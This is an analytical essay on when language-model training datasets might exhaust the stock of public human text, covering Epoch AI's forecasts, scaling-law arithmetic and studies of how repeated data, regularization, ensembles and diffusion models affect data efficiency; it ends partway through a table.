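The second step turns compute into tokens, usually with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues put GPT-4's compute at about 5×10^25 FLOP, which gives a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's table has 2.1×10^25 FLOP, which by the same rule gives 8.4 trillion, yet it lists the dataset at 4.9 trillion. The square root does reduce errors in the compute: even a mistake by a factor of 31 changes the token count by only 5.6. A wrong ratio can do as much damage, however, as models with public datasets show:

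| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens predicted at 20 per parameter | Tokens reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8×10^25 | 11 trillion | 16 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4×10^24 | 3.4 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8×10^24 | 4.0 trillion | 36 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7×10^24 | 5.7 trillion | 33 trillion |

The compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is calculated from its 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter predicts the number of training tokens reasonably well for Llama 3.1, a dense model that its developer overtrained only slightly. For the three mixture-of-experts models, it predicts between a ninth and a quarter of the actual number. If the closed models have a similar design, the rule's estimates for them are probably too low, unless the compute estimates are too high.

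Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Because of his position, this is much better evidence than a benchmark comparison, but it gives an upper limit for a group of models, not a figure for any one of them. As backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, the limit covers later training stages as well as pretraining, so pretraining alone used even less compute.

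A single sentence from Anthropic led Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the compute of frontier models, to cut an estimate of the training data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models by almost two thirds. Nesov had guessed that the models had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which comes to 78 trillion tokens and 3×10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov revised the guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens and 7×10^25 FLOP. Both guesses also rely on assumptions about the cost of running the models and the number format used in training, so the new one could be just as far off.

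Kaplan's statement does not set an upper limit for the whole industry. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If Fable 5 used 3×10^26 FLOP, which is a guess, it would have trained on about 55 trillion tokens at the same ratio of 60. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's experience also may not apply to its competitors. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than other developers, but has no access to their figures.

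### Whether growth has slowed

Among models with published dataset sizes, growth has slowed since the spring of 2025, though it has not stopped everywhere. DeepSeek more than doubled its dataset between V3 and V4, in about a year and a half, or roughly 1.7-fold a year. The datasets of closed models may have grown faster, but the uncertainty in their estimated sizes is larger than a year or two of growth, so the estimates can't show whether growth has slowed.

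Scarcity is one possible cause. The largest cleaned collections of open web text have about 30 trillion tokens, many of them duplicates, and the largest published training sets are now about that size. A developer that relies on Common Crawl can double its dataset again only by loosening its filters, repeating text, crawling more of the web itself or finding other sources. Each of these is harder than taking more of an existing archive, as developers did in 2023 and 2024.

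But scarcity in this sense is partly a choice. The Olmo 3 team left most of its cleaned general web documents unused, which suggests it wasn't trying to build the largest possible dataset. DeepSeek also puts quality first in describing its new corpus, but that corpus is much larger than its previous one. A preference for good text can explain why some developers stay at 15 or 20 trillion tokens, but it doesn't by itself prevent growth.

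A more general reason is the cost of compute. DeepSeek would have had to triple V4-Pro's pretraining compute to reach 100 trillion tokens, the size that growth of 2.4-fold a year would have required by mid-2026. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, which applies only loosely to mixture-of-experts models, this would have lowered the loss by about 0.008, compared with 0.057 for going from GPT-3's 0.3 trillion tokens to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. Richer companies did have enough compute. In 2024, Meta used about four times as much compute on Llama 3.1-405B as DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed for its 33 trillion tokens, enough to train a model of V4-Pro's size on about 130 trillion.

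Developers can also spend the compute on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the training algorithm rewards good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The improvement came from reinforcement learning. When compute spent on that stage improves a model more than training on another 50 trillion tokens of mediocre web pages, a developer has reason to stop enlarging its dataset well before it has used all the text on the web.

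## When training datasets would reach the size of the stock

The exhaustion date is the year in which the largest training dataset would be as large as the effective stock. Forecasters calculate it from the size of the stock, the size of the largest dataset today and the rate at which datasets grow. Of these three inputs, estimates of the stock have changed the most since 2022, and the forecast dates have changed with them.

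### The forecasts of 2022

A few months after the Chinchilla result, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in the essay *chinchilla's wild implications* that training data would soon limit language models. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the amount of high-quality text estimated in the essay was enough to train a compute-optimal model only 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Such a model would have about 112 billion parameters and, at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, would need about 2.2 trillion tokens.

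Epoch AI put dates on the problem that November. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, projected the growth of datasets in two ways, once from past growth and once from the compute that developers were likely to have. They compared both projections with three stocks, and gave these medians and 90% intervals:

| Stock | Date from past growth | Date from projected compute |
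|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023 to 2025) | 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
| All text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) |

High-quality text meant books, news, scientific papers, code, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. The estimate for the stock of all text was far less certain, ranging from 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words, because the group's models included a theoretical estimate of recorded human speech.

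News reports often give 2026 as the date in this forecast, as O'Brien (2024) did for the Associated Press in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data*. The paper's summary said "before 2026", but both medians fell in 2024. The group also called its assumptions unrealistic because they left out any major improvement in how efficiently models use data. Some of its members, when polled, saw only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

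### The 2024 forecast

In the 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues kept the two projections but compared them with a much larger stock of 300 trillion tokens of public text, adjusted for quality and repetition.

The first projection assumes that datasets will keep growing at their past rate of 2.4-fold a year. The second starts from a forecast of training compute and converts it into tokens with the square-root rule, D = √(20C/6). The first doesn't account for the possibility that developers will lack the compute to process such large datasets. The second assumes that developers will choose the dataset size that gives the lowest loss, which they often don't do. Each projection contributes half of the probability in the final forecast.

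The median exhaustion date is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal training run would then take about 5×10^28 FLOP. This is a thousand times the 5×10^25 FLOP that the group assumed for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold increase would take five years and end in early 2028. (The square-root rule gives 2.7×10^28 FLOP for exactly 300 trillion tokens, about half the published figure, but at fourfold growth a factor of two is only six months.)

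Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers could keep improving models for another three to six years after that date by training larger ones on the same text, though with shrinking gains. Counting from 2028, progress from this approach would level off between 2031 and 2034.

### The date by hand

The projection from past growth is simple enough to check on a pocket calculator. In April 2024 the largest published dataset was that of Llama 3, with 15 trillion tokens. Reaching 300 trillion takes a 20-fold increase, and at 2.4-fold growth a year the time needed is

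log(20) / log(2.4) = 3.4 years

which leads to the autumn of 2027. At 3.7-fold a year, Epoch AI's other published growth rate, it takes 2.3 years and leads to the summer of 2026.

Uncertainty about the size of the stock accounts for much of the published interval. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, they would reach a stock of 100 trillion tokens in mid-2026 and one of 1,000 trillion in early 2029. Dates in the 2030s require slower growth as well as a large stock. At 1.9-fold a year, the low end of the group's range, datasets would reach 1,000 trillion tokens in late 2030.

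The same reasoning gives the delay from any new source of text. If datasets grow by a factor of g each year, multiplying the stock by k postpones the exhaustion date by

delay = log(k) / log(g)

| Stock multiplied by | Delay at 1.7-fold growth | Delay at 2.4-fold growth | Delay at 3.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.2 years | 0.1 years | 0.1 years |
| 2 | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
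| 5 | 3.0 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 4.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 30 | 6.4 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |

Additional sources of text would delay the date only briefly because training datasets grow exponentially. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, adding a tenth to the stock delays the date by about six weeks, and a stock ten times as large delays it by only 2.6 years.

The formula also explains why the forecast moved from 2024 to 2028. Between the two papers, the estimate of usable text rose about 30-fold, which delays the date by 3.9 years if datasets grow 2.4-fold a year. The fivefold increase that Villalobos and colleagues attribute to filtered web text accounts for 1.8 of those years, and the allowance for repetition accounts for most of the rest. The group also raised its estimate of dataset growth from about 1.7-fold to 2.4-fold a year. At the old rate, the same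 increase in the stock would have delayed the date by more than six years.

All of this treats the stock as fixed, although people keep writing. Surprisingly, Google's index seems to have fluctuated around a stable average over the past decade, while the number of internet users grew by about 1.8% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear, since most studies find that 2 to 16% of links break each year. Google may also be limiting its index, or the estimates may miss growth outside Western countries. The explanation hardly matters for the exhaustion date. If the stock grew by 7% a year, as the 2022 paper estimated, the date would move from the autumn of 2027 to the first weeks of 2028.

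### The effect of overtraining

The 2028 median assumes compute-optimal training in the half of the forecast that depends on compute. With the same compute, fivefold overtraining uses 2.24 times as much text, which moves the date 0.9 years earlier under the delay formula. Hundredfold overtraining uses ten times as much text and moves the date 2.6 years earlier. These shifts agree with the published dates of 2027 for fivefold and 2025 for hundredfold overtraining.

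To see how much overtraining would pay, Villalobos and colleagues built a small economic model of a developer that sells access to a language model. The number of tokens customers buy is

I = I₀ · L^(−r) · P^(−h)

where L is the part of the loss that more parameters or data could remove and P is the price per token. A high r means that customers care a lot about quality, and a high h means that they care a lot about price. The developer has a fixed compute budget for training the model and running it, and chooses the model size and the amount of data that bring the most profit.

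The group tried several plausible values of r and h rather than estimating them from sales. It assumed r was at least 7, because the removable loss falls so slowly with compute that a lower value would give developers no reason to train larger models. With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the best policy is close to the Chinchilla ratio. Raising h to 2 makes fivefold overtraining the best choice, and with r = 10 and h = 2.4, the best choice is about hundredfold overtraining for a run of 5×10^25 FLOP. The model omits the cost of collecting text, so it probably overstates the case for extreme overtraining, which would become expensive once the easily collected pages were gone.

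A model can have a high ratio of training tokens to active parameters without using up the stock. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model's ratio is more than a hundred times Chinchilla's, but it trained on only 32 trillion tokens because it has so few active parameters. To use 300 trillion tokens at a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio, a developer would have to train a model with 150 billion parameters, which would take 2.7×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is nearly twice that, so at least one company has probably had enough compute to use up the stock, though no developer is known to have tried.

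### Unique tokens and repeated tokens

The projection from past growth is flawed because it measures datasets and the stock differently. Epoch AI's records count the unique data points in each dataset, according to Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), but only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens in the effective stock are unique. A developer that had trained on every usable page would have a dataset of 100 trillion unique tokens, so it would appear to have used only a third of the stock.

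If both the dataset and the stock are counted in unique tokens, the projected date moves from autumn 2027 to mid-2026. A dataset growing 2.4-fold a year takes 2.2 years to go from 15 trillion tokens to 100 trillion.

The compute-based projection does not have this problem, because D in the square-root rule is the number of tokens a model reads, including repeats. It has a smaller error in the other direction, because a model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one. The model therefore has to read more than 300 trillion tokens to learn as much as it would from 300 trillion new ones, and this takes extra compute. Since each projection has half the weight, correcting both errors would probably move the median earlier by less than a year. The correction is also uncertain, because many published token counts already include some repetition and synthetic data.

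### Whether developers want ever more text

Both projections also assume that developers will keep enlarging their datasets until they run out of text. When the revised forecast appeared, Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told O'Brien that ever larger models may not be necessary, since developers can also train models for particular tasks.

This assumption now looks weaker. Epoch AI's page *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Yet according to Kaplan's statement, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below 10^26 FLOP, which corresponds to at most 18 trillion tokens under the square-root rule. Anthropic evidently uses most of the additional compute for something other than larger pretraining runs for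 these models, such as experiments and serving customers.

Training models to reason also takes much less human text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with answers that a program could check. The model generated an estimated trillions of tokens while working on them. If developers put more of their compute into this kind of training, compute can keep growing while the demand for human text grows slowly.

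### Later projections

Epoch AI has returned to the question twice since the 2024 revision. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published later that year, compared the 15 trillion tokens in the largest known datasets with about 500 trillion on the indexed web, roughly 30 times as many. A compute-optimal developer would enlarge the model by the same factor, so training on the whole indexed web would take 30 × 30 = 900 times the compute, up to 8×10^28 FLOP. If compute grew fourfold a year, it would reach that level in about five years, around 2029.

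This calculation doesn't adjust for quality or repetition, but the result is close to the earlier one because the two adjustments largely cancel out. Keeping a fifth of the text and tripling its value through repetition leaves 60% of the original figure. When the institute included images and video, it raised its estimate to between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion effective tokens, which could support training runs of 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP.

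*AI in 2030*, from September 2025, gives no new median. Epoch AI again put the stock at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, and estimated that datasets were growing 2.7-fold a year. It concluded that the largest training runs could use all public human text before 2030, especially if developers overtrain, but that they might not, because the growth of human-written data could slow. The newest items on its *AI scaling* page, from April to November 2026, are mostly about chips and computing capacity, and none revises the data forecast.

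The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much smaller stock, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet, and describes the datasets of current models as approaching this limit. But 10 trillion tokens can't be the limit on training, because Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. The figure resembles the 2022 estimate, which Epoch AI had replaced two years before the report.

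Elsewhere, the same report cites more optimistic forecasts that the compute of the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data. It calls the supply of data after 2030 unclear. A 125-fold increase from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would be about 6×10^28 FLOP, close to the level at which Villalobos and colleagues expect compute-optimal training to use up public text. The two forecasts are therefore closer than the difference between 10 trillion and 300 trillion tokens suggests.

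A commenter in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects some trouble with the supply of text at the compute levels of 2026 and a lot of trouble at those of 2028 to 2030, but is not confident that text will run out by 2030. Most published research on data efficiency dates from when researchers took unlimited data for granted, so companies that look for ways around a shortage may well find them. The 2024 forecast is still the one people quote. The Living Library, a website that collects writing on governance and technology, repeats the range of 2026 to 2032 as the possible time of "peak data".

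### The forecasts and the record up to December 2026

The 2022 forecast for high-quality text was right about demand. It predicted that the largest dataset would reach the stock of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and in April of that year Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion. But developers didn't run out of text, because they had learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough to use them instead. Nostalgebraist's estimate of the supply, 2.2 trillion tokens, failed in the same way. Meta's Llama 2 dataset nearly reached that size in July 2023, and nine months later Llama 3's was almost seven times the estimate.

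The 2024 forecast has so far erred in the opposite direction, at least for datasets of known size. If the largest dataset had grown 2.4-fold a year from April 2024, it would have held about 155 trillion tokens by December 2026. The largest dataset that a developer has disclosed is still Qwen3's, which had 36 trillion tokens in April 2025. At 3.7-fold growth a year, datasets would have passed 300 trillion tokens in the summer of 2026, and there is no sign that any did.

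Training compute also seems to be below the projection. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would have reached about 1.3×10^27 FLOP by July 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is within a factor of three of that. By December 2026, the same growth would have reached 9×10^27 FLOP. Most of that year's Claude models stayed below about 10^26 FLOP, and although larger runs certainly exist, no public estimate comes close to 9×10^27.

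Restarting the calculation from December 2026 gives later dates. The table uses two starting points, the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 and 55 trillion, which is a guess at the number used to train Anthropic's Fable 5. The slower growth rate, 1.7-fold a year, is how fast DeepSeek's datasets grew between V3 and V4.

| Largest dataset in December 2026 | Growth per year | Reaches 100 trillion unique tokens | Reaches 300 trillion effective tokens |
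|---|---|---|---|
| 36 trillion | 2.4-fold | early 2028 | spring 2029 |
| 36 trillion | 1.7-fold | late 2028 | late 2030 |
| 55 trillion | 2.4-fold | mid-2027 | late 2028 |
| 55 trillion | 1.7-fold | early 2028 | early 2030 |

All of these dates still fall within the published interval of 2026 to 2032, but 2026 is almost over and no known dataset has come near the size of the stock. The dates also depend on datasets growing again. If developers keep spending their additional compute on later stages of training, the largest datasets may never reach the size of the stock.

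## What repeating the same text is worth

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the effective stock assumes that repetition triples the value of the unique text. This assumption rests on experiments in which researchers trained models on the same text many times.

Until 2023, most developers of large language models trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against reusing data at all. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how repeating data affects training. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on samples of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Training runs ranged from one epoch to 1,500.

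### The formula for effective data

In the largest comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters each trained on about 178 billion tokens. The tokens were all different for one model, while the other made four passes, or epochs, over 44 billion tokens and ended with a loss only 0.5% higher. Somewhat smaller models scored about as well on 19 language tasks after four epochs as after one, and their scores began to fall only with more repetition.

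To turn such results into a formula, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the shrinking contributions gives, to a close approximation,

D' = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is the number of epochs minus one. D' is the amount of fresh text that would be worth the same, and it replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. The constant R\* determines how quickly repeated text loses its value. A fit to 182 runs gave R\* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. For four epochs, R is 3, and

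D'/U = 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 3.7

Four epochs are therefore worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text. Under the formula, the text is never worth more than 16.4 times its length in fresh text, however long training continues.

Two other groups have since fitted the same formula to their own models. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu et al., 2025) found an R\* of about 31 for ordinary language models, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi et al., 2026) found 7.75. The table gives the value of repeated text, in epochs of fresh text, for all three constants.

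| Epochs | R\* = 7.75 | R\* = 15.4 | R\* = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 12.9 |
| No limit | 8.8 | 16.4 | 32 |

The value of four epochs hardly depends on R\*, but the ceiling on what repetition is worth varies almost fourfold. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for repetition to multiply the effective amount of data by 2 to 5. At R\* = 15.4, that takes between two and six epochs, where the fits in the table roughly agree.

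All of this applies to repeating a whole dataset. Repeating a small part of it very often is riskier. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model became significantly worse because 0.1% of its training data appeared 100 times. But moderate repetition of good text does seem to help. Muennighoff and colleagues got a better result from training about twice on the quarter of their data that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best than from training once on unfiltered text.

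### When more passes make the model worse

A model that reads the same text often enough starts to memorise it. Its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text rises, which is called overfitting. The formula for effective data cannot describe this, because D' only grows or levels off. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss on new text begin to rise midway through some runs, such as those with 44 epochs, and when they fitted R\*, they left out the runs that repetition had clearly harmed. Their curve therefore understates the harm from heavy repetition.

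Lovelace and colleagues measured the damage directly. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on FineWeb text for up to 16 epochs. From the single-epoch runs they predicted what each model's loss would have been if all its tokens had been new, and subtracted this from the actual loss. The difference grew faster than the number of repeats, and it was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest formula adds one term to Chinchilla's:

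L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1+R))^b + P·R·N/U

Here a repeated token counts as much as a new one in the data term, and the last term is a separate penalty for overfitting. With P = 0.023, this formula explains 95% of the variation in loss among the runs with repetition, compared with 58% for the formula for effective data. A version with four fitted constants explains 99%. Its penalty is

3.27×10^−7 · R^1.675 · (N/U^0.6355)^1.345

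For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, going from one epoch to eight lowers the data term by 0.83 and adds a penalty of 0.135, so the repetition clearly helps. Going from eight epochs to sixteen lowers the data term by only 0.15 and raises the penalty by 0.35, so it would be better to stop training at eight.

The two formulas also lead to different advice on how to spend compute. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more epochs, and Lovelace and colleagues recommend the reverse. The later group tested this by training the model that each formula considers best for 500 million unique tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP:

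| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Part of the disagreement arose because Muennighoff and colleagues took their Chinchilla constants from the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, and these constants fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch models badly. After Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants, the older formula also recommended larger models.

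A model's loss can rise without the model becoming less capable. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary model with a billion parameters on 1.5 billion tokens for 64 epochs. Its loss on new text rose, yet on multiple-choice questions the gap between the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers kept widening. This is probably because the model becomes overconfident on some passages, which raises the average loss without changing which answer it rates most likely. They also found that training on 10 billion tokens about ten times did only mild damage. A penalty based on loss may therefore overstate the harm to a model's abilities, at least for moderate overfitting.

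### Stronger regularization and ensembles

These experiments mostly used training settings that developers had chosen for when text is plentiful. Regularization discourages memorising by changing how a model is trained. The most common method, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a parameter stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. Its usual strength is 0.1.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can become if the text is fixed and compute is unlimited. Most of their experiments used only 200 million tokens of web text, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their baseline, the standard recipe with the best number of epochs and parameters, reached a loss of 3.75. When they tuned weight decay together with the other settings, the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this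 tuning, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, known as ensembling, worked even better. The models train on the same text but start from different random parameters and process the text in a different order, so they apparently learn different patterns. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated loss approaches 3.17 as both the number of models and their size grow without limit.

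Kim and colleagues expressed these gains as the amount of text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. Strong weight decay was equivalent to having 2.29 times as much text, and adding ensembles raised this to 5.17 times. Both figures are for hypothetical models of infinite size. The best models they actually trained reached 2.09 times with strong weight decay and 3.75 times with ensembles added.

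A large ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a developer can transfer much of its ability to a smaller model through distillation. The group had an ensemble of eight models generate text and trained one new model on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model was an eighth of the size of the ensemble, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of the new model's size. Even output from a single model, mixed with the original text, improved a new model of the same size.

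In a different experiment, the group gave an existing 3-billion-parameter model additional training in mathematics. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed a model trained on 73 billion, which the group counts as a 17.5-fold gain. But the 73-billion-token run used the original training settings, and using smaller batches on the 4 billion tokens had already raised the average score from 30.6 to 34.5. Some of the gain therefore comes from better settings rather than from repetition or ensembles.

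Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%, but made models worse when they were trained on each text only once. With 250 million unique tokens, the stronger setting gave better results only above about 3×10^18 FLOP, roughly 170 times the compute of one compute-optimal pass over the same text.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a further gain on top of strong weight decay by training each model on two versions of the text at once, the original and a copy with random tokens hidden. The model had to predict the next token in both. This lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million unique tokens, but by only 0.006 for the smallest model, which had 72 million parameters. Xu and colleagues estimate from further runs on up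 to 400 million tokens that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, though each training step needs a second pass through the model.

When the scarce text covers one subject, developers can also mix general web text into the training. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) tested this with only 4 million tokens of scarce text and found it up to 2.06 times as data-efficient as finishing training on the scarce text alone.

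### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns to fill gaps in a passage instead of always predicting the next token. It generates text by starting with a passage whose tokens are all hidden and filling them in over several steps. During training, a program hides a random share of a passage's tokens, from almost none to almost all, and the model predicts them from the remaining tokens on both sides. Because the program hides different tokens in every epoch, the model gets a different prediction task each time it trains on the same passage.

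Repetition seems to be much more useful for diffusion models than for ordinary ones. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. The ordinary models did better at first, but with 100 million tokens the best of them stopped improving after about 50 epochs, at a loss of 3.71. The best diffusion model reached a loss of 3.55 after 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting. In the formula for effective data, R\* was about 500 for diffusion models, and repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text for up to 100 epochs.

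Ni and colleagues found a similar advantage for diffusion models with more text. In their tests, a diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion, and they estimated the general advantage at more than threefold. They also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens, nearly all Python code. The diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on programming tests. But diffusion models also eventually overfitted when the dataset was small enough and the model large enough.

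This advantage requires much more compute. Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs more than 100 times the training compute of an ordinary model to reach its best performance. Generating text can also take far more operations, although chips can run many of them in parallel.

Later experiments suggest that much of the advantage came from comparing diffusion models with poorly regularized ordinary ones. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 600 million parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs and averaged their scores on six tests:

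| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8 |
| Ordinary, with random tokens hidden in its input | 48.0 |
| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Ordinary, with weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary, with dropout | 51.3 |

Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step, in this case a tenth of the values in some of its layers. Hiding tokens from an ordinary model made it perform almost as well as the diffusion model, and either of the two conventional methods improved it more.

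Prabhudesai and colleagues found that dropout and hiding tokens did not help ordinary models, and concluded that diffusion models benefit from learning to predict tokens in many orders. But they had applied dropout only to the attention layers, where Gao and colleagues also found little benefit, and had left weight decay at 0.1. When Xu and colleagues trained both kinds of model with a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary one. The reported loss of a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss, so this does not prove that the ordinary model was better, but the large gap had disappeared. Diffusion's threefold advantage therefore shouldn't be added to the gains from strong weight decay, since both come mostly from preventing the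 same overfitting.

### From small experiments to trillions of tokens

Except in the first study, researchers have tested repetition on datasets thousands of times smaller than those used to train current models. The table compares the size of each study's dataset with 30 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest published training sets.

| Study | Largest repeated dataset considered here | 30 trillion tokens is larger by a factor of |
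|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 44 billion tokens | 700 |
| Ni and colleagues | 10 billion | 3,000 |
| Gao and colleagues | 3 billion | 10,000 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.6 billion | 19,000 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 0.8 billion | 38,000 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 60,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.4 billion | 75,000 |

The 8.7-billion-parameter model in the first study is a useful test of the newer formulas for the overfitting penalty because it is far larger than any model used to fit them. Its loss rose by 0.5%, or about 0.011. The formula with one constant predicts a rise of 0.014. The version with four constants fits the small models better but predicts 0.039, more than three times the actual rise. The simpler formula's close prediction may be partly luck, because when Lovelace and colleagues fitted it to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, they got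 a value of P eight times smaller than in their own experiments.

Extrapolating further gives results that are hard to believe. A compute-optimal model trained for four passes over 100 trillion unique tokens would have 20 trillion parameters. For it, the formula with four constants predicts a penalty of 1.7, which would nearly double the loss. The simpler formula predicts a penalty of 0.014, still six times the gain from the three extra passes.

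The outlook is better for the models that developers actually train, because overtraining keeps N small compared with U. Suppose a developer trained a model with 49 billion active parameters, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has, for four epochs on 33 trillion unique tokens. The extra passes would lower the data term by about 0.004, and the penalty would be 0.0001 under one formula and 0.0014 under the other, so repetition would help under either. However, the inactive parameters of a mixture-of-experts model might add to the overfitting. Ni and colleagues found that, with 96 epochs on a billion unique tokens, a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, did worse than dense models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters.

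Compute is the main obstacle to using the better recipes. Kim and colleagues expect the gains to persist with more text, because loss fell at nearly the same rate for every recipe as the dataset grew from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. But their best ensemble had 35 parameters for every unique token, whereas a compute-optimal model has one parameter for every 20 tokens. Applying the ensemble's proportions to 100 trillion tokens would take about 3×10^31 FLOP, over 60,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Strong weight decay alone should start to help at around 5×10^29 FLOP, if the factor of 170 also holds for large datasets.

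Diffusion models are no cheaper. Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a formula for the compute at which a diffusion model overtakes an ordinary one:

C ≈ 192 × U^2.174

For 15 trillion unique tokens, this gives a threshold of about 10^31 FLOP. The threshold rises faster than the square of the dataset's size, so diffusion is most promising for subjects with little text, such as a rare programming language, and least promising for the web as a whole.

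### How far repetition could move the exhaustion date

The published forecast already assumes that repetition triples the value of unique text, so the date would change only if the factor were different. The next table applies the delay formula to 100 trillion unique tokens at two rates of dataset growth. The last two rows multiply the value of four epochs, 3.7, by the gains that Kim and colleagues measured without extrapolation. This is generous because their baseline already used the best number of epochs. That amount of repetition may be worth more or less than 3.7 at other scales.

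| Assumption | Value of unique text | Effective stock | Shift at 2.4-fold growth | Shift at 1.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
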